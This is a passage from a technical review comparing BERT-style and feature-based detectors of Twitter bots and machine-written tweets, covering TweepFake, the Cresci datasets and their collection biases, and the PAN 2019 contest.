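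RoBERTa's lead over the older methods also comes mostly from fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged 11% of tweets by people, compared with about 21% for the character CNN and 25% for the bag of words. It caught 90.2% of the machine-written tweets, compared with 90.8% for the CNN and 86.9% for the bag of words.

### GPT-2 against older generators

Accuracy differs greatly between generators, which the overall figure does not show. Fagni and colleagues showed these differences in a heat map, and Frej and colleagues give the figures for the original RoBERTa alongside those for their own models. The "Others" category covers mixed and unknown methods.

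| Detector | GPT-2 | RNN | Others | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (2021) | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, first version | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, second version | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned as a detector | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| SVM on BERT vectors (2024) | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Character CNN and GRU (2024) | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

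Almost every method detected RNN tweets easily, so RoBERTa had little room to do better on them. It missed about a quarter of the GPT-2 tweets. GPT-2 wrote only 30% of the machine tweets in the test set but roughly four in five of those that RoBERTa missed. If GPT-2 had written all the machine tweets, and half the test tweets had still been human, RoBERTa's accuracy would have been about 0.82. With only RNN tweets, it would have been about 0.95. The overall accuracy of 0.896 depends heavily on which bots the researchers happened to find.

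In the original study, the character GRU caught more GPT-2 tweets than any other detector, including all the fine-tuned transformers. Fagni and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks may handle word order in short texts slightly better. A simpler explanation is that the GRU labeled more tweets as machine-written overall, which would also increase the number of GPT-2 tweets it caught. It correctly identified only 74% of human tweets, compared with 89% for RoBERTa.

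The two XLM-RoBERTa models in the table show this trade-off. The first model's detection rate for GPT-2 tweets was 13 percentage points higher than the second's, but its false-positive rate on human tweets was also 8 points higher. The first model caught more GPT-2 tweets than the 2024 character network and wrongly flagged fewer human ones, so a transformer can beat a character network on GPT-2 tweets when the two flag tweets at similar rates. AUC would have been a fairer comparison, but neither study reports it.

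In Fagni and colleagues' results, twelve of the thirteen detectors correctly identified a larger share of the machine-written tweets than of the human ones. The results therefore support their conclusion that machine-written tweets are harder to recognise for GPT-2, but not in general.

GPT-2 also did poorly as a detector, although Garcia-Silva and colleagues had found it better than BERT at spotting bots. On TweepFake it caught only 67% of the GPT-2 tweets, fewer than RoBERTa did, even though one might expect a model to be especially good at recognising its own kind of text.

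### When few posts come from bots

Half the tweets in the test set came from bots, which is far more than a detector would usually meet on a platform, and precision falls as bots become rarer:

precision = recall × p / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of tweets that come from bots, and specificity is the share of human tweets that the detector labels as human. RoBERTa's recall and specificity were both close to 90%, so this example assumes a detector with rates of exactly 90% and a sample of 1,000 tweets.

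| | Half from bots | 5% from bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bot tweets | 500 | 50 |
| Bot tweets flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Human tweets | 500 | 950 |
| Human tweets flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 450 / 500 = 90% | 45 / 140 = 32% |

The detector makes the same proportion of mistakes on each kind of tweet in both cases. But when bots are rare, the 10% of human tweets it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of bot tweets it catches, so about two out of three flagged tweets are human. To keep precision at 90% with the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 human tweets, a specificity of about 99.5%.

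The right value of p is uncertain. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (Veit and Lones, 2025) still cites Varol and colleagues' estimate that 9% to 15% of accounts are bots. If the same shares held for tweets, precision would be between 47% and 61%. But bots may post more or less than people do, and many only repost human text.

RoBERTa's lower false-positive rate matters more when bots are rare. On the balanced test, its precision was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the bag-of-words SVM. If bots wrote 5% of tweets, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.30 for RoBERTa and 0.16 for the SVM. RoBERTa would wrongly flag 2.3 human tweets for every machine-written tweet it caught, and the SVM would wrongly flag 5.4. A moderator would notice that difference, although neither detector could safely suspend accounts by itself.

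These estimates assume that the error rates hold elsewhere, but the human tweets all come from 17 people whom bot makers chose to imitate. The rate of false alarms could be quite different for ordinary users.

### Twenty-three bots

Although the collection contains many tweets, six bots wrote 73% of the machine-generated ones, and a single account wrote nearly half of the GPT-2 tweets. A detector could therefore do well by learning patterns specific to a few programs.

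The test set holds about a tenth of the tweets from each group of generators, as a random split would produce. The same bots therefore probably appear in both training and test data, as authors probably do in the data of Garcia-Silva and colleagues. Pairing bots with the people they imitate reduces the advantage a detector gains from this overlap, because a person's favourite topics don't reveal whether the person or the bot wrote a tweet. A bot's own quirks, such as often breaking off mid-sentence, would still identify it. A stricter test would exclude whole bots from the training data, together with the people they imitate, and check whether the detector can tell their tweets apart.

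### Newer generators

Four of the five TweepFake researchers soon tested detectors on tweets from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in *On pushing DeepFake Tweet Detection capabilities to the limits* (Gambini, Fagni and colleagues, 2022). They improved the detection of GPT-2 tweets by tuning the best detectors and combining them, but every detector lost accuracy "dramatically" on GPT-3 tweets. These tweets still shared some hidden features with the output of GPT-2 and older generators, so the detectors may have learned something that carries over, though far too little to maintain their accuracy.

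GPT-3 is also old now. *DACTYL* (2025), which introduces a newer collection of machine-written texts, places TweepFake in the "Pre-ChatGPT Era" and notes how much generators have improved since. Many TweepFake bots used models that their owners had fine-tuned on one person's tweets. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that this technique still helps machine-written posts pass as human.

Scores reported with TweepFake have nevertheless risen. Sweidan, Farouk and colleagues (2026) report 97.12% accuracy with DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, in *DeBERTa-based framework for detecting machine-generated content on social media*. This isn't directly comparable with RoBERTa's 89.6%, because they give the figure for their framework as a whole and used both TweepFake and PHEME, a collection of tweets about rumours.

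Even a perfect score on TweepFake would be weak evidence that a detector works on text from current models. Detectors trained on more recent collections also generalize poorly. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), two of them scored almost perfectly on the kind of data they were trained on, but did much worse on posts from AI-driven bots found in the wild.

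## Near-perfect scores on the Cresci spambot data

For years, researchers have tested bot detectors on two collections of Twitter accounts that Stefano Cresci and colleagues published in 2015 and 2017. The best detectors classify at least 98% of the accounts correctly. On the 2017 collection, a rule that checks only whether an account has ever tweeted the word "earthquake" also reaches that accuracy. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues describe the rule in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* and trace its accuracy to the way the human accounts were chosen.

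A high score on this collection is therefore poor evidence that a text model has learned how bots write. The best feature-based detectors score higher on it than BERT-style models do.

### Where the accounts came from

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, assembled the larger collection from several sources.

| Group | Accounts | Tweets per account | How the researchers found them |
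|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3,474 | 2,411 | answered a question on Twitter |
| Rome election bots | 991 | 1,625 | retweeted a candidate for mayor |
| Talnts bots | 3,457 | 124 | tweeted the hashtag of a phone app |
| Amazon bots | 464 | 3,057 | posted suspicious links to products |
| Older spam bots (four groups) | 2,661 | 2,311 | came from an earlier study, or spammed scams and job offers |
| Fake followers | 3,351 | 58 | bought from three online vendors in 2013 |

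The Rome bots were almost 1,000 automated accounts that a marketing firm used on behalf of one of the runners-up in the city's 2014 election. They used stolen photos and invented biographies, and had thousands of followers. They posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations, songs and YouTube videos, but whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted the post within minutes.

Cresci and colleagues checked the suspected bots by hand, comparing each account with all the others to find shared behaviour. They confirmed as bots 50% of the candidate's retweeters, 94.5% of the accounts that used the Talnts hashtag and 89% of those that posted the Amazon links.

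To find humans, Cresci and colleagues sent Twitter users a simple question, checked the replies by hand and kept the accounts that answered. They described the sample as random, but these people had all tweeted the word "earthquake", and an automated account had then asked them for more information about their situation. Cresci later confirmed that the accounts came from a project on monitoring natural disasters through Twitter.

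The 2015 collection contains the same 3,351 fake followers and about 1,950 humans. Some of the humans had followed an account called @TheFakeProject and solved a CAPTCHA. The others had used the Italian election hashtag #elezioni2013 and passed a manual check. The humans contributed about 1,350 tweets each, compared with 58 for the fake followers, so the amount of text alone is nearly enough to tell the two groups apart.

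Most of the labels are probably right, because a purchase, a CAPTCHA or hundreds of near-simultaneous retweets is better evidence than an annotator's impression of a profile. But the bots and humans in the data differ in many ways that have nothing to do with automation.

### Text models against features

Wei and Nguyen tested their BiLSTM, which used only the text of tweets, on two parts of the 2017 collection. One part mixed the Rome bots with an equal number of humans, and the other did the same with the Amazon bots. They compared it with several existing detectors, including these three:

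| Detector | Evidence | F1, Rome bots | F1, Amazon bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botometer (then BotOrNot) | text and account features | 0.288 | 0.761 |
| Clustering | 14 statistics on links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 0.944 | 0.923 |
| "Digital DNA" | types and contents of successive tweets | 0.977 | 0.923 |
| BiLSTM | text | 0.963 | 0.926 |

The digital DNA method encodes each account's behaviour as a string of characters and looks for accounts with similar strings. It scored 0.014 higher than the BiLSTM on the Rome bots and 0.003 lower on the Amazon bots, where the gap amounts to a few accounts. It also needed no labelled examples. Wei and Nguyen fairly describe the BiLSTM's results as competitive without hand-made features, but the results don't show a gain in accuracy.

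The BiLSTM's large lead over Botometer is weak evidence for the value of text. Botometer was a ready-made service trained on other accounts, whereas the BiLSTM was trained on this collection. The two scores also come from different mixtures of accounts. Botometer detected 20.8% of the Rome bots and correctly classified 91.8% of the humans, which would give an accuracy of 56% on a test with equal numbers of each, but its listed accuracy is 73.4%. On such a balanced test, its F1 would be about 0.32, which is still very low.

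It is also unclear whether the BiLSTM was tested on accounts it had been trained on. The two test sets together contain all 1,455 bots that Wei and Nguyen used, so the training bots must have come from those same sets. They don't explain how they kept training and test accounts separate, or how they combined an account's tweets into one decision.

Shevtsov and colleagues make a more direct comparison in the 2025 version of *BotArtist*, between their detector's scores and those from an earlier benchmark that used the same training and test split.

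| Detector | Evidence | F1, Cresci 2015 | F1, Cresci 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (Wei and Nguyen's method) | text | 0.827 | 0.784 |
| RoBERTa | text | 0.958 | 0.943 |
| BotArtist | profile features | 0.983 | 0.970 |
| Best of the other detectors | text and account features | 0.988 | 0.993 |

RoBERTa beat the BiLSTM by 0.131 and 0.159, so the pretrained transformer was much better than the older network at using the text. But it scored 0.025 and 0.027 below BotArtist, which used no tweets. The BiLSTM scored well below the figures Wei and Nguyen reported, perhaps because the benchmark covered more kinds of bot than the Rome and Amazon groups.

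*Are You Human?* (Dukić, Keča and Stipić, 2020) found that BERT's embeddings detected bots better when combined with additional features. It also found that logistic regression did better than a deep neural network. The baseline was BERT without the additional features, so the result doesn't show whether BERT outperforms feature-based classifiers.

Their data probably came from a contest rather than directly from Cresci. They predicted authors' gender as well as detecting bots, the same two tasks that Rangel and Rosso (2019), in *Overview of the 7th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2019*, had set for a contest on Twitter accounts. Dukić and Kržić (2021), in *Detection of Hate Speech Spreaders with BERT*, later used a similar mix of BERT, simple indicators and logistic regression for another PAN task. The distinction may matter less than it seems, since Hays and colleagues list both Cresci collections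 among the sources of the PAN 2019 data.

### Very short decision trees

Hays and colleagues searched the literature for public Twitter datasets that several peer-reviewed studies had used. They selected eleven, and found 58 papers that relied on at least one of them. On each dataset they trained short decision trees like the one for the Gilani accounts, with at most four questions, and looked for the best published result to compare them with. They gave the trees only the kinds of features that the published detector had used. If a shorter tree did nearly as well as a longer one, they reported the shorter one.

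| Dataset | Main source of bots | Questions | Accuracy | Points below best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci 2017 | spam campaigns and bought followers | 1 | 98% | 2 |
| Cresci 2015 | bought followers | 3 | 98% | 1 |
| Midterm 2018 | hashtags of the US election | 1 | 97% | 1 |
| Yang 2013 | accounts that posted malicious links | 4 | 96% | 3 |
| PAN 2019 | several older datasets combined | 2 | 92% | 3 |
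| Caverlee 2011 | decoy accounts | 2 | 91% | 8 |
| TwiBot-20 | the network around well-known users | 1 | 82% | 5 |
| Feedback 2019 | accounts that Botometer had misjudged | 3 | 80% | 1 |
| Stock 2018 | tweets about shares | 3 | 80% | no comparison |
| Gilani 2017 | Twitter's public stream | 3 | 77% | 9 |
| RTbust 2019 | accounts that retweeted Italian tweets | 4 | 71% | 22 |

Accuracy overstates how well the trees perform on datasets where one class dominates. Humans make up 91% of Yang 2013, for example, and the tree's F1 there was 0.71, 0.19 below the best published score. On most of the datasets, though, the trees came about as close to the best published scores on F1 as they did on accuracy.

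The questions often reflect how the researchers collected the accounts. On Cresci 2017, at least two questions each reached 98% on their own, and one was whether the account had used the word "earthquake". On Caverlee 2011, the useful question was when the account was created. The researchers ran their decoys for about eight months from December 2009, and few of the spammers they caught had opened their accounts more than a month before the decoys started. On TwiBot-20, the tree split accounts by whether Twitter had verified them, and the dataset's makers had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

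The same explanation fits RTbust, an apparent exception. Its makers identified bots by suspicious patterns in the timing of their retweets, but Hays and colleagues had no timing data to give the tree. They suspect that a simple rule using that data would do much better.

They also checked whether bots of the same type looked alike across datasets. Two datasets contained fake followers that researchers had bought from vendors. A single question was enough to identify which dataset a fake follower came from with 97% accuracy. For spam bots, a decision tree with up to four questions identified the right dataset out of seven 97% of the time. One clue was that the Rome bots often tweeted in Italian, while the other spammers used English or posted only links.

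### How collection can pass for detection

In Cresci 2017, every account from the earthquake project is human, and every account from a spam campaign or a vendor is a bot. A model can therefore label accounts correctly by identifying their source, without detecting automation. Readers can't tell from the score which of these the model learned to do.

The difference appears on new accounts. Suppose we apply the one-question rule to 900 ordinary users, 5% of whom have ever tweeted the word "earthquake", and 100 bots that never have. The rule flags all the bots but also 855 of the people, so its accuracy is 14.5%, compared with 98% on the original collection.

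A BERT-style model can learn such shortcuts too. Wei and Nguyen found that the most frequent words and phrases in their data included "Check awesome" and "Creative Writing" for the Amazon bots, and "haha", "lol" and "happy birthday" for the humans. A text model could separate these groups by telling advertising from conversation. It might then miss a bot that chats, and flag a person who advertises a book.

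One possible defence is to hide the topic from the classifier. Heidari and Jones used BERT to extract the sentiment of tweets as evidence of automation in *Using BERT to Extract Topic-Independent Sentiment Features for Social Media Bot Detection* (2020), which Hays and colleagues cite among the detectors that rely on these benchmark datasets. Using sentiment should stop a classifier from memorising the word "earthquake". But sentiment also depends on who is in the sample, because advertisements are usually more cheerful than tweets from people caught in an earthquake. A topic-independent model can therefore still learn how the accounts were gathered.

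Deleting the telltale word wouldn't solve the problem either, because another single-question rule is about as accurate. These easy rules also leave little room to compare methods. If checking for one word classifies 98% of the accounts correctly, a better model can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points.

### Testing on other collections

Hays and colleagues tested whether a simple rule for separating bots from humans carries over from one dataset to another. They trained random forests of 100 trees on one dataset at a time and tested them on each of the others, using four features that nearly all the datasets share: the number of followers, accounts followed, tweets posted and user-made lists that include the account. Most of the forests did no better than guessing on a different dataset, and some did clearly worse. A forest can fall below chance if it is trained on a dataset where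 the bots are very active and tested on one where the humans are.

They then trained on all but one of the datasets and tested on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly. Balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57 on six of the ten datasets tested this way, where random guessing would give 0.5.

Scores were much higher on the Cresci collections, at 0.84 for 2017 and 0.83 for 2015, mostly because many of their bots also appear in other collections. When Hays and colleagues left out the 2015 collection, the forest was still trained on all of its bots, because they are also in the 2017 collection. When the 2017 collection was left out, the training data still included its fake followers, which make up 31% of its bots, and another 1,000 of its bots that also appear in Yang 2013.

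These tests used account features, so they don't directly show how well BERT would transfer. Hays and colleagues think it implausible that a more powerful model would do much better. They are probably right about the four counts they used, but this is less obvious for text, which might contain clues that the counts lack. Settling the question for text requires a transfer test with text models.

Results from Shevtsov and colleagues in 2025 suggest a similar problem within a single model. When they trained BotArtist on nine datasets at once, its F1 fell from 0.983 to 0.827 on Cresci 2015 and from 0.970 to 0.873 on Cresci 2017, even though the training data still included accounts from both. A plausible reason is that rules that work on the Cresci accounts conflict with patterns in the other seven datasets, so the model can't rely on those rules as heavily.

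### The reply from the datasets' makers

Four of the five researchers behind the 2017 collection and two members of the Botometer team answered the criticism in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025). They accept that simple classifiers can expose biases in a dataset, but they disagree with the critics mainly about what that implies.

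A 98% score is weak evidence that a detector is useful if a rule that is useless in practice can score just as high. The trees would be useless in practice because they exploit information that researchers had used to select or label the accounts, such as Twitter's verification mark. They therefore can't show that general-purpose detectors are bad. That is one objection to the trees, but Hays and colleagues had made the same point themselves and stressed that they weren't proposing the trees as detectors.

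Cresci, Yang and colleagues also call it unfair to compare a specialised tree with a general-purpose model on the data the tree was trained on. That would be a good objection to comparing a tree with Botometer, but it is weaker for comparisons with published detectors trained on the same dataset, as the strongest ones for Cresci 2017 were.

They argue that bots in a dataset look alike because one operator usually creates a whole group of them for one purpose, so they share traits no matter who collects them. Researchers also can't draw a random sample of all bots, because operators hide them and nobody knows how many exist. Some bias is therefore unavoidable, and a narrow dataset isn't always the fault of its makers.

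This explains the bots well but not the 3,474 human accounts, since no operator directed them to tweet about earthquakes. Even if a complete sample of bots was impossible, researchers could have drawn the human accounts from a wider population or from people who discussed the same topics as the bots.

Their objection to a verdict on the whole field is stronger, because Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples. Methods such as digital DNA look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The success of these methods on the Rome bots depends mainly on how similar those bots are to one another, so an odd sample of humans should affect the results less. These methods would still need testing on campaigns that their designers hadn't seen.

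Another problem, according to the reply, is that many new detectors are trained at least partly on obsolete data. Cresci and colleagues bought their fake followers in 2013, so even a perfect detector of those accounts might recognise few of the bots now in use.

### What the campaigns still show

The campaigns themselves were still real. The Rome bots retweeted each of one candidate's posts within minutes, and they made up half of the accounts that retweeted the candidate. The bots fooled some people, including tens who tried to start conversations with them.

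Twitter had also missed most of the spambots. When Cresci and colleagues checked years after the accounts were created, Twitter had suspended 4.6% of the Rome bots and none of the Amazon bots, but 73.5% of the fake followers, which were much cruder.

People also did badly at spotting these bots. Cresci and colleagues paid Twitter users 10 cents for every five accounts they classified, and excluded anyone who failed more than 30% of the test questions. At least three people judged each account, and the majority decided its label. The majority verdicts correctly identified 8% of the Rome bots, 51% of the Amazon bots and 92% of the humans. The bots were hard to recognise from their profiles and posts, so a 98% score from one question is even more suspicious.

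The Rome data could have supported a fairer test. About 990 other accounts retweeted the same candidate, and the researchers couldn't confirm them as bots. Careful labelling might have identified many as ordinary supporters. A text model would have needed something other than an interest in one candidate or an earthquake to separate those supporters from the bots.

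## English and Spanish accounts judged on text alone: the PAN 2019 contest

In the 2019 edition of PAN, a yearly series of text analysis contests, researchers had to separate bots from people using nothing but 100 tweets from each account. Classifiers with hand-chosen text features won in both languages, correctly classifying 96.0% of the English accounts and 93.3% of the Spanish accounts. The one entry that the organisers list as using BERT classified 93.3% of the English accounts correctly, which was no better than their own simple baseline.

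The contest's format seems to suit simpler methods, mainly because much of the evidence lies in how an account's tweets resemble one another. BERT was only months old at the time, so the teams may not have known how to use it well, but Kenyeres and Kovács (2022), in *Twitter bot detection using deep learning*, later fine-tuned it on the same English accounts and still classified only 85.2% of the test accounts correctly.

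### Rules and accounts

Rangel and Rosso, who ran the contest, evaluated entries from 56 teams. Each team submitted a program instead of a list of answers and ran it on the organisers' machines.

| Language | Training accounts | Test accounts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4,120 | 2,640 |
| Spanish | 3,000 | 1,800 |

Half the accounts in each set were bots. No test account appeared in the training data, so teams could not gain by recognising an author, as was probably possible with the tweets used by Garcia-Silva and colleagues. Teams also had no follower counts, profiles or posting times, so if an n-gram classifier beats BERT here, it does so using the same information.

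The test is still in-domain. Some bots came from older collections, including those of Cresci and colleagues, and the organisers found others by searching for phrases such as "I'm a bot". At least two annotators had to agree on each bot. The humans came from collections that PAN had built for earlier contests. Bots and humans therefore came from different sources, and accounts from one spam campaign may appear in both the training and test data. The two-question decision tree that Hays and colleagues trained on this collection reached 92%, which suggests that many of the accounts are easy to classify.

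### What the entries scored

An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words or characters. "Apply now" is a word 2-gram, and "apply" is a character 5-gram. Most teams counted n-grams or measured style, for example by the share of tweets that are retweets, and fed the numbers to an SVM or another standard classifier.

| Method | English accuracy | Spanish accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on word counts and style (best in English) | 0.960 | 0.882 |
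| Boosted trees on several kinds of text features | 0.950 | 0.906 |
| SVM on character and word n-grams (best in Spanish) | 0.936 | 0.933 |
| Baseline: random forest on character n-grams | 0.936 | 0.897 |
| Baseline: random forest on single words | 0.936 | 0.883 |
| Ensemble that included BERT | 0.933 | not entered |
| CNN | 0.918 | 0.916 |
| Median of all entries | 0.906 | 0.870 |
| Baseline: word embeddings | 0.903 | 0.844 |
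| Recurrent network with attention | 0.894 | 0.848 |

Only four teams beat the character baseline in English, while ten did in Spanish. Joo and Hwang's BERT ensemble classified seven fewer accounts correctly than that baseline, a difference well within sampling error. The ensemble also used n-grams and counts of stylistic elements, so its 93.3% accuracy can't be credited to BERT alone.

The overall ranking makes the BERT entry look much worse than it was. PAN ranked entries by the average of their accuracies in detecting bots and predicting the gender of human users, in both English and Spanish. Joo and Hwang, who submitted the BERT entry, competed only in English and came 42nd overall, although their accuracy in detecting English bots was the eighth best.

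Traditional classifiers led the contest. The highest-ranked neural network, a CNN by Polignano and de Pinto, came eleventh. It scored about two points below the character baseline in English but about two points above it in Spanish, where it had the fourth-best score, so neural networks did not always do worse than n-gram models.

### Why counting words worked so well

The single-word baseline used only the 200 most frequent words for English and 100 for Spanish. Lists that short must consist largely of words like "the" and "I", plus common Twitter elements, and can't include many names of products or candidates. The English random forest still classified 93.6% of accounts correctly, so most of these bots differed from people in very general writing habits.

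The winning system was similar but more carefully tuned. Pizarro (2019), in *Using N-grams to detect Bots on Twitter*, joined each account's tweets into one document and replaced links, mentions and hashtags with generic tokens. An SVM then classified each account by its n-grams. Pizarro searched automatically for the best settings and called this tuning "fundamental". For English bots, the search selected character n-grams of length one to three, and word pairs and triples that occurred in at least 10% of the accounts. Few phrases are that common, so the classifier could make little use of topics that only a few accounts discussed.

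Joining the tweets also makes repetition visible. If a bot posts 100 job adverts that end with "apply now" and differ only in the job and the city, a person might have posted any one of them. But the joined document contains "apply now" 100 times, which almost no person's tweets would. An n-gram count detects this directly, as does the share of distinct words or of retweets. A BERT model that classifies each tweet separately cannot compare one advert with another.

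The number of accounts matters too. The English training set contains 412,000 tweets from only 4,120 authors. A random forest with 200 word counts can learn from a few thousand examples, but fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT's weights and probably needs more variety than these authors provide, even after pretraining.

Dukić and Kržić faced a more extreme version of this problem in the 2021 hate speech contest, where they had only 200 labelled authors. They joined each author's tweets in groups of 20, which gave them 2,000 training examples short enough for BERT. This added no new authors, and some groups may have contained no hate speech. Fine-tuned BERT reached 72% on 100 test authors, and their mix of BERT, indicators and logistic regression reached 75%.

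### Fitting 100 tweets into BERT

If a tweet takes about 40 tokens, 100 tweets take 4,000, nearly eight times BERT's limit. Cimino and dell’Orletta (2019) describe an early workaround in *A Hierarchical Neural Network Approach for Bots and Gender Profiling*. They joined the tweets with a separator, kept five chunks of 500 tokens, and fine-tuned a separate copy of multilingual BERT for each chunk. For a new account, all five models classified all five chunks, and the majority of the 25 votes determined whether the account was labelled a bot, a man or a woman.

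They compared this with an SVM on a wide range of hand-chosen text features and with a recurrent network that combined GRUs and an LSTM. These are the F1 scores on the development data, a set of accounts for choosing between models before the final test:

| Model | Bots | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on text features | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GRU and LSTM | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

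BERT was worse than the SVM only at recognising bots. It was far better at recognising women and slightly better at recognising men, so the fine-tuning had worked for part of the task. Cimino and dell'Orletta suggest that BERT did poorly because its training text was not from social media and because it had no hand-chosen features. They also used the multilingual version for a task in English, which probably lowered its accuracy, because that version spreads the same 110 million weights over 104 languages.

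The discarded text may have mattered less. At 40 tokens per tweet, the five chunks would cover only about 60 of the 100 tweets, but the recurrent network had the same limit of 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy hardly changed when Cimino and dell'Orletta gave it everything. They submitted the recurrent network because it had the best average over the three classes. It scored 0.908 on the official bot test, almost three points below the character baseline. (Rangel and Rosso's overview lists this team among the SVM users, apparently by mistake.)

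Kenyeres and Kovács avoided the length limit by fine-tuning BERT on single tweets, each given its account's label, and then combining the predictions. They compared BERT with an LSTM that used pretrained Twitter word embeddings.

| Level and rule | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Single tweets | 0.753 | 0.828 |
| Accounts, majority vote | 0.873 | 0.849 |
| Accounts, mean probability | 0.878 | 0.852 |
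| Accounts, second LSTM over the tweets' vectors | 0.892 | 0.838 |

BERT leads by 7.5 points on single tweets, consistent with the single-tweet gains in TweepFake and in the experiments of Garcia-Silva and colleagues. But it falls behind on whole accounts, so testing only single tweets would have favored the model that was worse at finding bots.

The reversal is possible because a majority vote corrects mistakes only when they are scattered across accounts. If the LSTM had an independent 75% chance of classifying each tweet correctly, a majority vote over 100 tweets would be wrong for fewer than one account in a million. It was wrong for 12.7% of accounts, so the errors must cluster in certain accounts. BERT's errors cluster even more. It misclassified most of the tweets in 15.1% of accounts, and those accounts must contain at least two-fifths of all the tweets it got wrong.

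BERT also made about 370 errors in one direction and 23 in the other, based on its account-level precision of 0.976 and recall of 0.721 on this balanced test. Kenyeres and Kovács report that BERT labelled too many people as bots. A different threshold, chosen on the validation accounts, would probably have corrected part of this imbalance, so the 85.2% accuracy likely understates what the model could do. But it would have to gain more than eight points to match a random forest on 200 words.

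Their best system, a boosted classifier that used the LSTM's prediction alongside more than 160 hand-chosen features, reached 90.0%. Without the LSTM's prediction, the classifier had reached about 89%.

In *Bot and Gender Profiling Task of Twitter Using RoBERTa Pre-Training Model*, Sun and Ning (2024) also combined the two approaches and got better results. They gave RoBERTa's vectors to an SVM and added hand-chosen features one group at a time.

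| Features | English accuracy | Spanish accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa vectors | 0.930 | 0.894 |
| plus n-grams | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| plus emotion | 0.944 | 0.924 |
| plus number of retweets | 0.950 | 0.930 |

(Sun and Ning label the columns the other way round, but they also list other teams' official English scores under Spanish, so they have probably swapped the headings.)

The hand-chosen features added 2.0 points in English and 3.6 in Spanish, so these simple counts captured information that RoBERTa's vectors lacked. Sun and Ning didn't test the counts without RoBERTa, so their results don't show whether RoBERTa improved on the counts alone. They also claim an improvement over three contest entries, but those entries were scored on the official test, while Sun and Ning used cross-validation, repeatedly training on four-fifths of their data and testing on the rest.

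### Which bots escaped

Rangel and Rosso sorted the bots into four types and kept this information from the teams. The table gives the median share of each type that the entries mistook for people.

| Type | What the account posts | Missed, English | Missed, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | a fixed pattern, such as job offers | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Feed | news or retweets on one topic | 21.2% | 8.1% |
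| Quote | quotations, lyrics or jokes | 9.0% | 19.6% |
| Advanced | text from Markov chains and similar programs | 24.4% | 23.0% |

Nearly every method caught template bots, which repeat themselves. Feed and quote bots are harder to detect from wording because they mostly post sentences that people wrote. The teams also had trouble with Markov chain bots, which most detectors in TweepFake had recognised easily. Of the 53 English entries, 42 classified one such bot as human. The difference may be because the TweepFake detectors had probably trained on tweets from the same bots they were tested on.

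People who mainly share news look like feed bots. Rangel's own account was in the test set, and 35 of the 42 Spanish entries labelled it a bot. Rangel had also written a bot to pass as a human marketer, and at most 13 of 53 entries labelled it human. These error rates are not specific to BERT, but any text model would have difficulty classifying an account that posts only headlines.

### From English to Spanish

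The median entry scored 3.6 points lower in Spanish than in English. The best English system fell from 0.960 to 0.882, below the Spanish character baseline, and another fell from 0.935 to 0.792. Pizarro's SVM, which was tuned separately for each language, lost only 0.3 points. Its Spanish settings used longer character sequences, of three to five characters, and kept rarer ones.

The Spanish training set was 27% smaller than the English one and the bots were different accounts, so the results don't show that Spanish bots are harder to detect in general. Feed bots were the easier type to detect in Spanish and quote bots in English, so the difficulty depended on the particular accounts as well as on the language. The results do show that a method's rank in one language is a poor guide to its rank in another.

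### Multilingual encoders and other languages

Multilingual encoders could remove the need to build a new detector for every language. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa learn from text in about a hundred languages with one shared vocabulary, so sentences with similar meanings in different languages tend to get similar vectors. A classifier trained on English vectors might therefore work in a language with no labelled bots. Neither Cimino and dell'Orletta nor Sun and Ning trained a classifier in one language and tested it in another.

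Martín-Gutiérrez and colleagues built Bot-DenseNet (2021) to work in any language. According to Veit and Lones, multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa turn the account's user name, description and language setting into a vector of 768 or 1,024 numbers. The system joins this vector to other data about the account, and a separate neural network classifies the result.

Bot-DenseNet provides a different kind of evidence from PAN's. It encodes the text of an account's profile description, which is often a single line, and combines it with account data such as follower counts, which mean the same thing whatever the language. If such a system works across languages, the account data may be the reason, rather than the multilingual encoder.

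In *Spot the bot*, Gromov, Dang and colleagues (2024) worked from text alone in five languages, using hand-chosen features and no BERT-style model. Their "bots" are text generators, not social media accounts. They compared literary works with the output of four language models, training on text from GPT-2 and the Russian model YaLM and testing on text from an LSTM and a multilingual GPT. Testing on unseen generators makes this a stricter test than TweepFake's.

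Some of their features treat a text as a path through the space of word embeddings, and measure how unpredictable the path is (its entropy) and how much structure it has (its complexity). Others group short runs of words into clusters and measure how tight the clusters are. The F1 scores of three combinations show how much the results depend on language:

| Features and classifier | Russian | English | German | French | Vietnamese |
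|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances within clusters, random forest | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Entropy and complexity, random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| All features, SVM | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

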